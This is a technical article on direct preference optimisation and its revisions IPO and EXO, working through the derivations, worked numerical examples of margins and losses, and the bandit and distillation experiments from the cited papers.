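# IPO and EXO: two revisions of direct preference optimisation

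## Direct preference optimisation and the quantities its successors change

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements of its answers. Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to such pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function, which gradient descent can minimise directly on the pairs.

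Six researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in May 2023. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested it on summarising Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to compare each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, won about 57%. The largest models in the paper had 6 billion parameters, which was small even then, but developers soon applied DPO to bigger ones. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

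Many revisions followed. Two of them go back to the derivation of the loss and find fault with a step in it.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) comes from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a Google DeepMind paper by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Mark Rowland, Bilal Piot and four colleagues. They first posted the paper on 18 October 2023 and published it in 2024 at AISTATS, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics.

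Efficient exact optimisation (EXO) comes from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Haozhe Ji, Cheng Lu, Yilin Niu, Pei Ke, Hongning Wang, Jun Zhu, Jie Tang and Minlie Huang published it in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024.

In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) use the same abbreviation for implicit preference optimisation, an unrelated technique in which a language model labels its own training pairs. The model reads each of several responses along with a question about whether the response is suitable. The response for which the model assigns the highest probability to "Yes" becomes the preferred one, the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one, and standard DPO then trains on the pair. The technique changes where the pairs come from but not DPO's loss.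 Below, IPO always means the DeepMind method.

### Pairs, rewards and the penalised objective

A language model assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Researchers call this distribution a policy. The formulas omit x because it stays fixed within any one comparison. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so anyone who can run the model can compute it.

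Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations. In the textbook case, developers sample two responses from π_ref and a person picks the one they prefer. The preferred response is labelled y_w (for "win") and the rejected one y_l (for "lose"). Developers often reuse public data instead, so the distribution μ that the responses were sampled from may belong to a different model. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with a set of dialogues from an unknown model. To bring π_ref closer to μ, they fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses and used the result as their reference policy.

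To get from choices to numbers, DPO and most RLHF rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a scalar reward r(y), and that the probability of preferring y to y' depends only on the difference:

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. Chess ratings work similarly, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the reward as an Elo score. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the preference probabilities.

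RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second penalises π for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], and the coefficient β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is reliable only for responses like those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy would find responses that score well without being good. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

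### From the objective to a loss on pairs

The objective has an exact solution. Dividing J by −β turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Since r(y)/β equals log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into one log-ratio, with π(y) on top and π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) underneath. The lower quantity is the reference policy reweighted by reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1 over all responses, so let Z be its sum and define

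π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z, where Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the optimal policy is π*.

A smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from π_ref towards responses with higher reward. Suppose π_ref gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.52 at β = 10, 0.73 at β = 1, and more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

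Knowing the formula for π* does not by itself help anyone train a model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are around 10^94 responses of just twenty tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of a response. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so in a pair it cancels. What remains is the margin

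h = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)],

which measures how far training has moved the policy towards y_w and away from y_l, relative to where it started. For the optimal policy, the probability that a person prefers y_w is exactly σ(βh). DPO puts the policy in training in the place of the unknown π* and looks for the policy under which the recorded labels are most probable. That means minimising, on average over the data,

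L_DPO = −log σ(βh).

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π_ref gives every response a probability above zero, each reward function has exactly one counterpart of the form β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], differing from it only by a constant for each prompt. Such a constant changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so restricting rewards to this form loses no generality.

### One pair in numbers

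Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source implementation, illustrates the data format with the prompt "The sky is", the preferred response "blue" and the rejected response "green". Suppose the log-probabilities partway through training are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Response | log π_ref | log π | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue (y_w) | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| green (y_l) | −3.0 | −4.6 | −1.6 |

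The probability of "blue" has risen from 0.37 to 0.55, and that of "green" has fallen from 0.05 to 0.01. The margin is h = 0.4 − (−1.6) = 2.0. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.04 and −0.16, and their difference βh is 0.2. The policy therefore implies a probability of σ(0.2) = 0.55 that a person prefers "blue", and the loss is −log 0.55 = 0.598. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so h is 0 and the loss is log 2 = 0.693 for any β.

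The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−βh) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

An appendix to the DPO paper prints this with the two responses swapped inside the sigmoid. The version in the main text is correct, and Lambert derives it line by line in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF. For the example pair, the weight β σ(−βh) is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so a step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of "blue" and lowers that of "green", each with this weight.

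The weight depends on how well the policy already orders the pair. It is 0.05 at the start of training, 0.012 at h = 20, and 0.055 at h = −2, where the policy has moved the wrong way. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. The weight shrinks as h grows but never reaches zero, so DPO has no target margin, meaning a finite value of h that minimises the loss.

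With β = 0.5 and the same log-probabilities, βh is 1, the loss is 0.313 and the weight is 0.134. The larger β makes the same margin count as much stronger evidence that the policy has the pair in the right order.

DPO can lower its loss while the preferred response becomes less likely, because h is a difference and does not determine how either response's probability changes. If the log-probability of "blue" had fallen to −1.5 and that of "green" to −5.5, the margin would still be 2.0 and the loss 0.598.

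### Forward KL, reverse KL and label smoothing

KL divergence is not symmetric, and EXO turns on the difference between its two directions. With the optimal policy π* as the target, the forward KL is

KL(π*‖π) = Σ π*(y) log[π*(y)/π(y)],

and the reverse KL is

KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)],

with both sums running over all responses. The forward version averages over what the optimal policy would answer, the reverse version over what the trained policy does answer.

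Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and the optimal policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the trained policy gives A 0.99 and B 0.01. The forward KL is 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) = 1.61, and the reverse KL is 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) = 0.64. The forward KL is larger here because the trained policy almost never gives B, which the optimal policy gives half the time. If the trained policy's probability of B approached zero, the forward KL would grow without limit, but the reverse KL would never exceed log 2, about 0.69.

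If we exchange the two distributions, so that the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.99 and the trained policy splits evenly, the forward KL is 0.64 and the reverse KL is 1.61. The reverse KL is larger because it heavily penalises the trained policy for giving, half the time, an answer that the optimal policy almost never gives.

Both divergences are zero when the policies match, so the choice of direction would not affect the final result for a model that could reproduce π* perfectly. For a model that cannot, the forward KL favours covering all the responses π* might produce, while the reverse KL favours concentrating on responses to which π* assigns high probability.

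Label smoothing is a simpler device, and it concerns the labels. A recorded preference amounts to a distribution over the pair: probability 1 that y_w is better and 0 that y_l is. Smoothing replaces (1, 0) with (1 − ε, ε) for some small ε. Applied to DPO, it gives the loss

−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh),

which for the "blue" and "green" pair at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 comes to 0.618 instead of 0.598. This is conservative DPO (cDPO), and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains ε there as the chance that a label is wrong, with a value between 0 and 0.5.

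EXO needs smoothing for another reason. Its loss on pairs is a reverse KL with the label distribution in the denominator, so a label of exactly zero would make the loss infinite. Hugging Face's trainer offers both IPO and EXO as settings of its DPO loss. For EXO, Hugging Face requires an ε above zero and recommends 0.001.

### What IPO and EXO object to

The derivation of DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy being trained can become π*. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues credit Rafailov's team with showing that DPO and RLHF share an optimum when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preference data perfectly and RLHF has found the optimal reward. They add that the optima also match under somewhat broader conditions.

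Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object that DPO still uses Bradley-Terry rewards in place of preferences. They argue that when the labels on a pair are unanimous or nearly so, the margin can grow without bound and the penalty for leaving the reference policy stops being effective. Ji and colleagues object that DPO, in its general form, minimises the forward KL, whereas the original objective uses the reverse KL. Because a real language model cannot match π* exactly, they argue, the two lead to different policies.

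## How DPO can lose its tie to the reference model

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make their case against DPO by way of a more general objective, which they call Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). Its ingredients are preference probabilities instead of rewards. Let P(y ≻ y') be the true probability that a person prefers y to y', and let Ψ be any non-decreasing function that turns a probability into a real number. ΨPO looks for the policy that maximises

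E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from the policy π and y' from the sampling distribution μ. (The IPO paper writes τ for the coefficient throughout. It is β here because the subject is still DPO.) A policy does well on the first term if its responses tend to beat responses from μ, and Ψ sets how much each level of preference is worth.

### Rewards as log-odds

One choice of Ψ gives back both RLHF and DPO. It is the log-odds, or logit:

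Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)).

The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, so if the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ turns P(y ≻ y') into r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' gives r(y) minus the mean reward under μ. That mean does not depend on the policy, so the ΨPO objective equals the RLHF objective J(π) up to a constant, and the same policy maximises both. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO also has this optimum under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Proposition 1 of the IPO paper states that all three share the same optimum.

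The optimal policy has the familiar form, with an average of Ψ in the place of the reward:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β), where g(y) = E_μ[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))].

The proposition shows that RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds of winning a comparison. This is an odd objective because it can reward a small gain in a probability near 1 more than a much larger gain in the middle of the range. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.20 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. At a probability of 1, the log-odds are infinite.

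### The ideal margin

DPO has no target margin for a pair with a single label. Suppose instead that many people label the same pair, and a share q of them prefer the first response. The average loss is then

−q log σ(βh) − (1 − q) log σ(−βh),

which has the same form as the label-smoothed loss, with the minority share 1 − q where ε was. Its derivative with respect to h is β(σ(βh) − q). Setting this to zero gives the ideal margin, h = logit(q)/β.

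The last column below takes the simplest case, in which only two responses are possible and π_ref gives each a probability of 0.5.

| Share q preferring the better response | logit(q) | Ideal margin at β = 0.1 | Ideal margin at β = 10 | Optimal probability of the better response at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
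| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1 |

At β = 0.1, even a preference of 0.8 gives a margin of 13.9, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about a million. The shift is this large because β is small, and a developer who wants a more cautious policy can raise β. Raising β doesn't help when the preference is unanimous, because the margin is then infinite for any β. The policy has to give the losing response a probability of zero.

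The KL penalty allows this because KL(π‖π_ref) increases only slightly when the policy drops a response. In the earlier example, the reference policy gave "green" a probability of 0.05. A policy that never says "green", and shares the freed probability among the other responses in proportion, has a KL divergence of −log 0.95, or about 0.05. The penalty is therefore about 0.05β, which cannot outweigh an infinite difference in reward.

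DPO loses its tie to the reference model only when preferences are certain or nearly certain. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, DPO's coefficient works as it should. As it grows, the optimal policy approaches π_ref, and as it shrinks, the policy approaches one that always gives the most preferred response.

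Some preferences are certain. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of mathematics, where one solution in a pair is correct and the other is wrong. Even then, driving the wrong solution's probability towards zero can make the correct one less likely too, because the two often share many tokens.

### Certainty from a few labels

People disagree about most prompts, and the problem arises when there are too few labels to show the disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a true preference of 0.8. If three people label the pair independently, all three choose the better response with probability 0.8³ = 0.51. The estimate from the data is then 1, and the ideal margin rises from 13.9 to infinity. With only one label, the estimate is always 0 or 1, and one time in five the infinite margin favours the worse response.

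Preference datasets often have only one label per pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses DPO's loss in this case. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Each pair's margin h can then change independently of the others, and its loss, −log σ(βh), approaches zero only as h goes to infinity. Every global optimum therefore has infinite margins, for any β > 0.

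Under the same assumptions, a policy is optimal as long as it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response some probability, however small. So an optimal policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data.

A real language model has no separate parameter for each response, so training on one pair affects the others. Conflicting labels on similar prompts should therefore limit the margins to some extent. Fisch and colleagues reply that their assumptions are more realistic than they look, because a model has billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already seen the same degenerate policies in small experiments that used abstract actions instead of text.

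### Does a separate reward model help?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem in practice, even though it fits its reward model to the same labels with the same Bradley-Terry loss, because the reward model "ends up being underfit". The best-fitting rewards for unanimous labels are infinite, but developers regularise reward models, which keeps the rewards finite. The KL penalty therefore still constrains the policy in the second stage. On this view, DPO loses a safeguard when it skips the reward model.

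Proposition 4 in the same paper narrows down what this safeguard could be. If some finite reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, then RLHF with that reward and DPO have the same optimal policy, whether or not real preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof uses the match between reward functions and implicit rewards that Rafailov and colleagues established, which makes the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function equal to the DPO loss of its optimal policy. Suppose r minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. If another policy had a lower DPO loss than r's optimal policy, its implicit reward would have a lower Bradley-Terry loss than r, a contradiction.

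Assuming that a finite minimum exists rules out exactly the unanimous case. This assumption is still standard. For example, *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which derives statistical guarantees for a variant of DPO, considers only policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that one of them minimises the loss on the data.

So when a finite optimum exists, training a separate reward model doesn't change it. When none exists, both losses push towards infinity. Any advantage for RLHF must come from how people build and train the reward model. For example, a separate reward model may fit preferences that the policy cannot. Proposition 4 assumes the policy can be any distribution, but *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a real network with a fixed set of parameters can express only some reward functions as implicit rewards.

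The other source is the point at which training stops. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that a fully fitted reward model fails as DPO does. Their example has three options, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first option with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, and its fitted reward then ends up infinitely far above the third's. The third option wins with probability 0.27, and a policy that follows the fitted rewards then settles on an option whose true reward is 0.

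Developers avoid this in RLHF by stopping reward model training early. Zhu and colleagues note that a reward model can generally be trained for only one pass over the data, after which its loss on held-out comparisons can rise. The underfitting that protects RLHF therefore comes at least partly from early stopping, which developers can also use with DPO. If DPO training stops when the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair differ by 3, the margin is 3/β, the same as for RLHF's optimal policy when the reward model's scores for them differ by 3. The two methods can still treat responses outside the training pairs differently. Fisch and colleagues cite earlier findings that explicit reward models are more accurate on those responses than DPO's implicit one.

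### Reward model distillation

Fisch and colleagues also built a method that comes close to a direct test of the argument. It puts the reward model back but leaves out reinforcement learning. First they train an ordinary reward model r_t on the preference data. Then they train the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the explicit ones, by minimising

[r_t(y_1) − r_t(y_2) − βh]²,

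where h is now the margin of y_1 over y_2. They call this reward model distillation. The loss needs no label on the pair, since the reward model supplies the comparison.

The target margin is the difference in reward divided by β. If two responses' rewards differ by 2, the target is 20 at β = 0.1 and 0.2 at β = 10, so β again controls how far the policy moves. Fisch and colleagues prove, without using the Bradley-Terry model, that if the rewards are finite and the pairs cover all possible responses, the policy that minimises this loss is the RLHF optimum for r_t. That policy has zero loss on every pair. Any other policy with zero loss must have the same ratios between its probabilities, and since probabilities sum to 1, it must be the same policy.

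For the main experiment, the researchers returned to summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model trained on human judgements, the "oracle", relabelled all the pairs and later scored the results. The researchers drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. It won 61% of the time in the full data, so the sets that favoured short summaries misrepresented the oracle's overall preference. They tuned every method on a validation set, trying values of β from 0.01 to 100 for DPO.

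Every version of distillation scored significantly higher than both DPO and IPO on the sets where the longer summary was preferred half the time or less. The best version was usually an ensemble, in which the policy could learn from any of five reward models trained on data with different length biases. When the training data strongly favoured long summaries, distillation from a single reward model did best.

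The advantage almost disappeared on data without an artificial bias. On Anthropic's Helpfulness data set, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the policies had these win rates against the model they started from:

| Method | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Distillation from an ensemble | 65.8% |
| Distillation from one reward model | 65.6% |
| DPO | 64.2% |

In a direct comparison, the ensemble version won 49.7% of the time and DPO won 46.9%, with the rest ties. Distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO, each winning 48.2% of the time.

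That last result comes closest to testing the underfitting argument on ordinary data, and it shows no benefit from the reward model. The results on biased data are more favourable, but finite margins may not explain them. Fisch and colleagues also tried DPO with an added penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), the direction that heavily penalises dropped responses. In their simplified analysis, this penalty gives DPO a finite target margin. The penalised DPO did no better than the distilled versions, so they conclude that distillation itself matters. The ensemble also had the advantage that its builders already knew length was the misleading feature.

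### Early stopping and small learning rates

No training run reaches an infinite margin, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the overfitting. How much it limits it can be estimated from the gradient. For a single unanimous pair, suppose that the margin grows in proportion to DPO's gradient weight, β σ(−βh). Solving for the margin after an amount of training t (the number of steps times the learning rate, in suitable units) gives

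βh + e^(βh) = 1 + β²t.

The exponential makes the margin grow very slowly. At β = 0.1, reaching a margin of 46 takes about 23 times as much training as reaching 13.9, and reaching 69 takes about ten times as much as reaching 46. A smaller learning rate has the same effect as fewer steps.

In this simple model, β also regains some of its influence. At t = 10,000, the margin is about 46 for β = 0.1, 9.2 for β = 1 and 1.4 for β = 10. All three would eventually go to infinity. As Fisch and colleagues write, β can limit the speed of the approach but "cannot alter the final destination". A developer who always stops after one or two passes over the data may never get near that limit, so for them the infinite optimum is mainly a warning against training for longer.

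However, Hu and colleagues prove that once early stopping, weight decay or any similar constraint limits the policy, the derivation that links DPO to RLHF no longer strictly holds. The stopped policy may be a good one, but it is no longer guaranteed to strike the balance between reward and KL penalty that β was supposed to set.

Finding one stopping point that suits every pair is also hard. Fisch and colleagues show this with a toy model that picks each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and DPO trains it to prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". The sentences differ only in "cat" and "dog", so training makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely. By the time the margin is 6, the probability of the preferred sentence has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, and that of "cat cat cat" has risen from 1.6% to 75%. The damage happens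 fastest when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to protect such pairs leaves the policy undertrained on pairs that differ more.

It is also not obvious when to stop training. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DPO runs on dialogue data that performed best early in the first pass through the data, while the KL divergence from the reference policy kept rising. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that stopping at the lowest loss on held-out pairs, the natural signal, did not select the best policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead changed the objective, replacing the logit with a bounded Ψ so that the optimum itself can stay close to the reference policy.

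## IPO's squared loss and its fixed target margin

The simplest bounded choice of Ψ is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. It turns ΨPO into identity preference optimisation (IPO), which looks for the policy that maximises

E[P(y ≻ y')] − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where τ takes the place of β. Under the logit, raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counted for more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the identity, these changes are worth 0.009 and 0.4. Certainty is worth 1, so no response can have an infinite reward.

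### The average win rate

The average win rate takes over the role of the reward:

p(y) = E_μ[P(y ≻ y')].

This is the probability that y beats a response drawn at random from μ. It doesn't require a Bradley-Terry model, and it exists even when preferences are cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

If μ is uniform, the average win rate ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower, and the candidate with the most points wins. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters gives the sum of its preference probabilities against all its rivals.

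A Borda winner can lose to another candidate head to head. Suppose that people prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.6 each, and that everyone prefers B to C. With a uniform μ, the average win rates are 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C, counting a response compared with itself as half a win. B comes first, although most people prefer A to B. If μ instead gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, A comes first, with an average win rate of 0.56 to B's 0.51.

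Social choice theorists call a candidate like A, which beats every rival by majority, a Condorcet winner. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that no fixed μ makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every possible set of preferences, although some μ will do so for any particular set that has such a winner. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, IPO ranks the responses in the same order for every μ. Otherwise, the choice of where the candidate responses come from influences which one IPO ranks first.

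### From win rates to recorded labels

With p(y) as the reward, a developer could train the policy by reinforcement learning, but would first have to estimate p(y). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues avoid both steps. They begin, as Rafailov's team did, with the exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y)/τ).

In the ratio between two responses the normalising constant cancels. Write h(y, y') for the margin of y over y'. The optimal policy then satisfies, for every pair,

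h(y, y') = [p(y) − p(y')]/τ.

Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, no margin of the optimal policy can exceed 1/τ. To turn these equations into something a computer can minimise, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take the average squared error over pairs from μ:

L(π) = E[(h(y, y') − [p(y) − p(y')]/τ)²].

The loss is zero at π*. Nobody can compute it, though, because nobody knows the win rates. The data contain only labels. Let I be 1 if the person preferred y and 0 if they preferred y'. Proposition 3 of the IPO paper states that the label can stand in for the difference in win rates, so that

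E[(h(y, y') − I/τ)²]

equals L(π) up to a constant that does not depend on the policy.

Substituting I for the difference in win rates works on average over all ordered pairs, but not for any single pair. For two equally good responses, for example, the difference is 0, while I averages 0.5. To see why it holds on average, let u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h(y, y') = u(y) − u(y'), and expand both squares. Both contain h², and the terms without h do not involve the policy, so only the cross-terms remain to compare.

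With the win rates, the cross-term contains

E[(u(y) − u(y'))(p(y) − p(y'))].

Multiplying out gives u(y)p(y) and u(y')p(y'), which have the same average because y and y' come from the same distribution. It also gives two mixed products, u(y)p(y') and u(y')p(y). The draws are independent, so each mixed product averages E[u] times E[p]. E[p] is ½, since two draws from one distribution are equally likely to win. The total is 2E[u(y)p(y)] − E[u(y)], or

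E[u(y)(2p(y) − 1)].

When the loss uses the label I, the cross-term contains E[u(y)I] − E[u(y')I]. The label's mean is p(y) for a fixed y and 1 − p(y') for a fixed y', because I = 1 means that y' lost. The difference is therefore E[u(y)p(y)] − E[u(y)(1 − p(y))], which is again E[u(y)(2p(y) − 1)].

A data set lists each pair once, with the winner first, but the pair could have come up in either order. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore count it both ways, once as (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with I = 0. The average of the two errors is

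½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²),

where h is the margin of y_w over y_l, as before. Dropping the constant leaves the loss

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2τ))².

The target margin is 1/(2τ), the same for every pair in the data.

For "blue" and "green", where h = 2, a τ of 0.1 gives a target of 5 and a loss of (2 − 5)² = 9. The gradient is

∇L_IPO = 2(h − 1/(2τ)) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)],

so gradient descent pushes "blue" up and "green" down, each with weight 6. At τ = 0.5 the target is 1, and the policy has already overshot it. The gradient changes sign, and training moves both responses back towards the reference policy. DPO pushes them further apart at any β.

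Published versions of the loss differ by a constant factor. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues printed it as above in November 2023 and multiplied it by τ in the AISTATS version. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) gives it as (τh − ½)², which is the original multiplied by τ². At the start of training with τ = 0.1, the three losses are 25, 2.5 and 0.25. They have the same minimum, and Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels such factors by scaling each step to the recent size of the gradients. The factor does matter when the IPO loss is added to another loss.

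### How far τ lets the policy move

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues test the new objective on the case that broke DPO, a unanimous preference. There are two responses, y1 always beats y2, and μ and π_ref are both uniform. Half the time a response meets itself, so the average win rates are ¾ and ¼. The optimal policy is

π*(y1) = σ(0.5/τ),

which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. DPO's optimum is 1 in all three cases.

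When people disagree, the target shrinks. If a share q of the labels on a pair favour the first response, the average loss is

q(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − q)(h + 1/(2τ))².

Setting its derivative to zero gives h = (2q − 1)/(2τ). The table compares this with DPO's ideal margin, logit(q)/β.

| Share q | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 10 | DPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
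| 0.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 46 | 0.049 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 5.0 | infinite | 0.05 | infinite |

IPO's margin is proportional to q − ½, so it hardly changes as q goes from near-certainty to certainty. The table also shows that the same coefficient value has different effects in the two methods. Close to q = 0.5, logit(q) is about 4(q − ½), so DPO moves the policy about four times as far as IPO does when β = τ. A comparison at equal coefficients therefore tests IPO under stronger regularisation than DPO. To match DPO on nearly even preferences, IPO needs τ = β/4.

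IPO's target margin is finite but can still be large. At τ = 0.01 it is 50, which multiplies the odds between two responses by about 5 × 10^21. IPO also fits wrong labels as readily as right ones, so when a pair's only label is wrong, it trains the model towards a margin of 1/(2τ) in the wrong direction. This error is bounded, unlike DPO's, but only a larger τ or more labels will reduce it.

*C2-DPO* (2025) describes IPO as a classifier that gives every preference pair the same soft label. At the target margin, τh is ½ whatever τ is, so on this reading the label is the Bradley-Terry probability that y_w wins, σ(½) ≈ 0.62.

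IPO is close to DPO with label smoothing. If ε is 0.38, the smoothed DPO loss has its minimum where σ(βh) = 0.62, so the target margin is 1/(2β), as in IPO with τ = β. Disagreement in the labels also changes the two targets in nearly the same way. For q = 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.1, the target margin is 2.96 for DPO with this much smoothing and 3.0 for IPO. People usually set ε to 0.1 or less in practice, far below 0.38, but the comparison shows that a bounded target does not require a squared loss.

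### The bandit experiments

The experiments in the IPO paper are bandit problems and involve no language model. The policy chooses among a few abstract actions and has one free parameter for each. The main experiments use three actions, y_a, y_b and y_c. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained each policy for 18,000 steps with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.01 and nine pairs per step, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The problems are small enough that readers can check the reported results by hand.

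In the first data set, y_a beats y_b, y_b beats y_c and y_a beats y_c, once each. DPO has no finite optimum, because making all three margins larger always lowers the loss. IPO cannot reach its target margin of 1/(2τ) on all three pairs, because the margin of y_a over y_c is the sum of the other two. Its loss is smallest when the margins are 1/(3τ) for y_a over y_b and for y_b over y_c, and 2/(3τ) for y_a over y_c. These margins agree with the average win rates of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. With a uniform reference policy, the optimal probabilities are as follows.

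| τ | y_a | y_b | y_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.344 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |

These figures fit the results of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who report that DPO always ended up choosing y_a with certainty, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large. Three comparisons can also form a cycle, which they mention but do not pursue. In a cycle every action wins once and loses once, so both losses have their minimum at the reference policy and DPO does not degenerate.

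The second reported experiment concerns an action, y_c, that never wins. DPO drove the probability of y_c to zero for every τ, and IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. The data set, as printed, cannot produce this result. It has two pairs, (y_a, y_b) and (y_b, y_a), with the winner written first. Neither pair contains y_c, so its parameter has no gradient under either loss. The two pairs contradict each other, so both losses have their minimum at h = 0. Random batches of nine could make the probabilities of y_a and y_b fluctuate a little, which would lower the probability of y_c slightly but would not bring it near zero.

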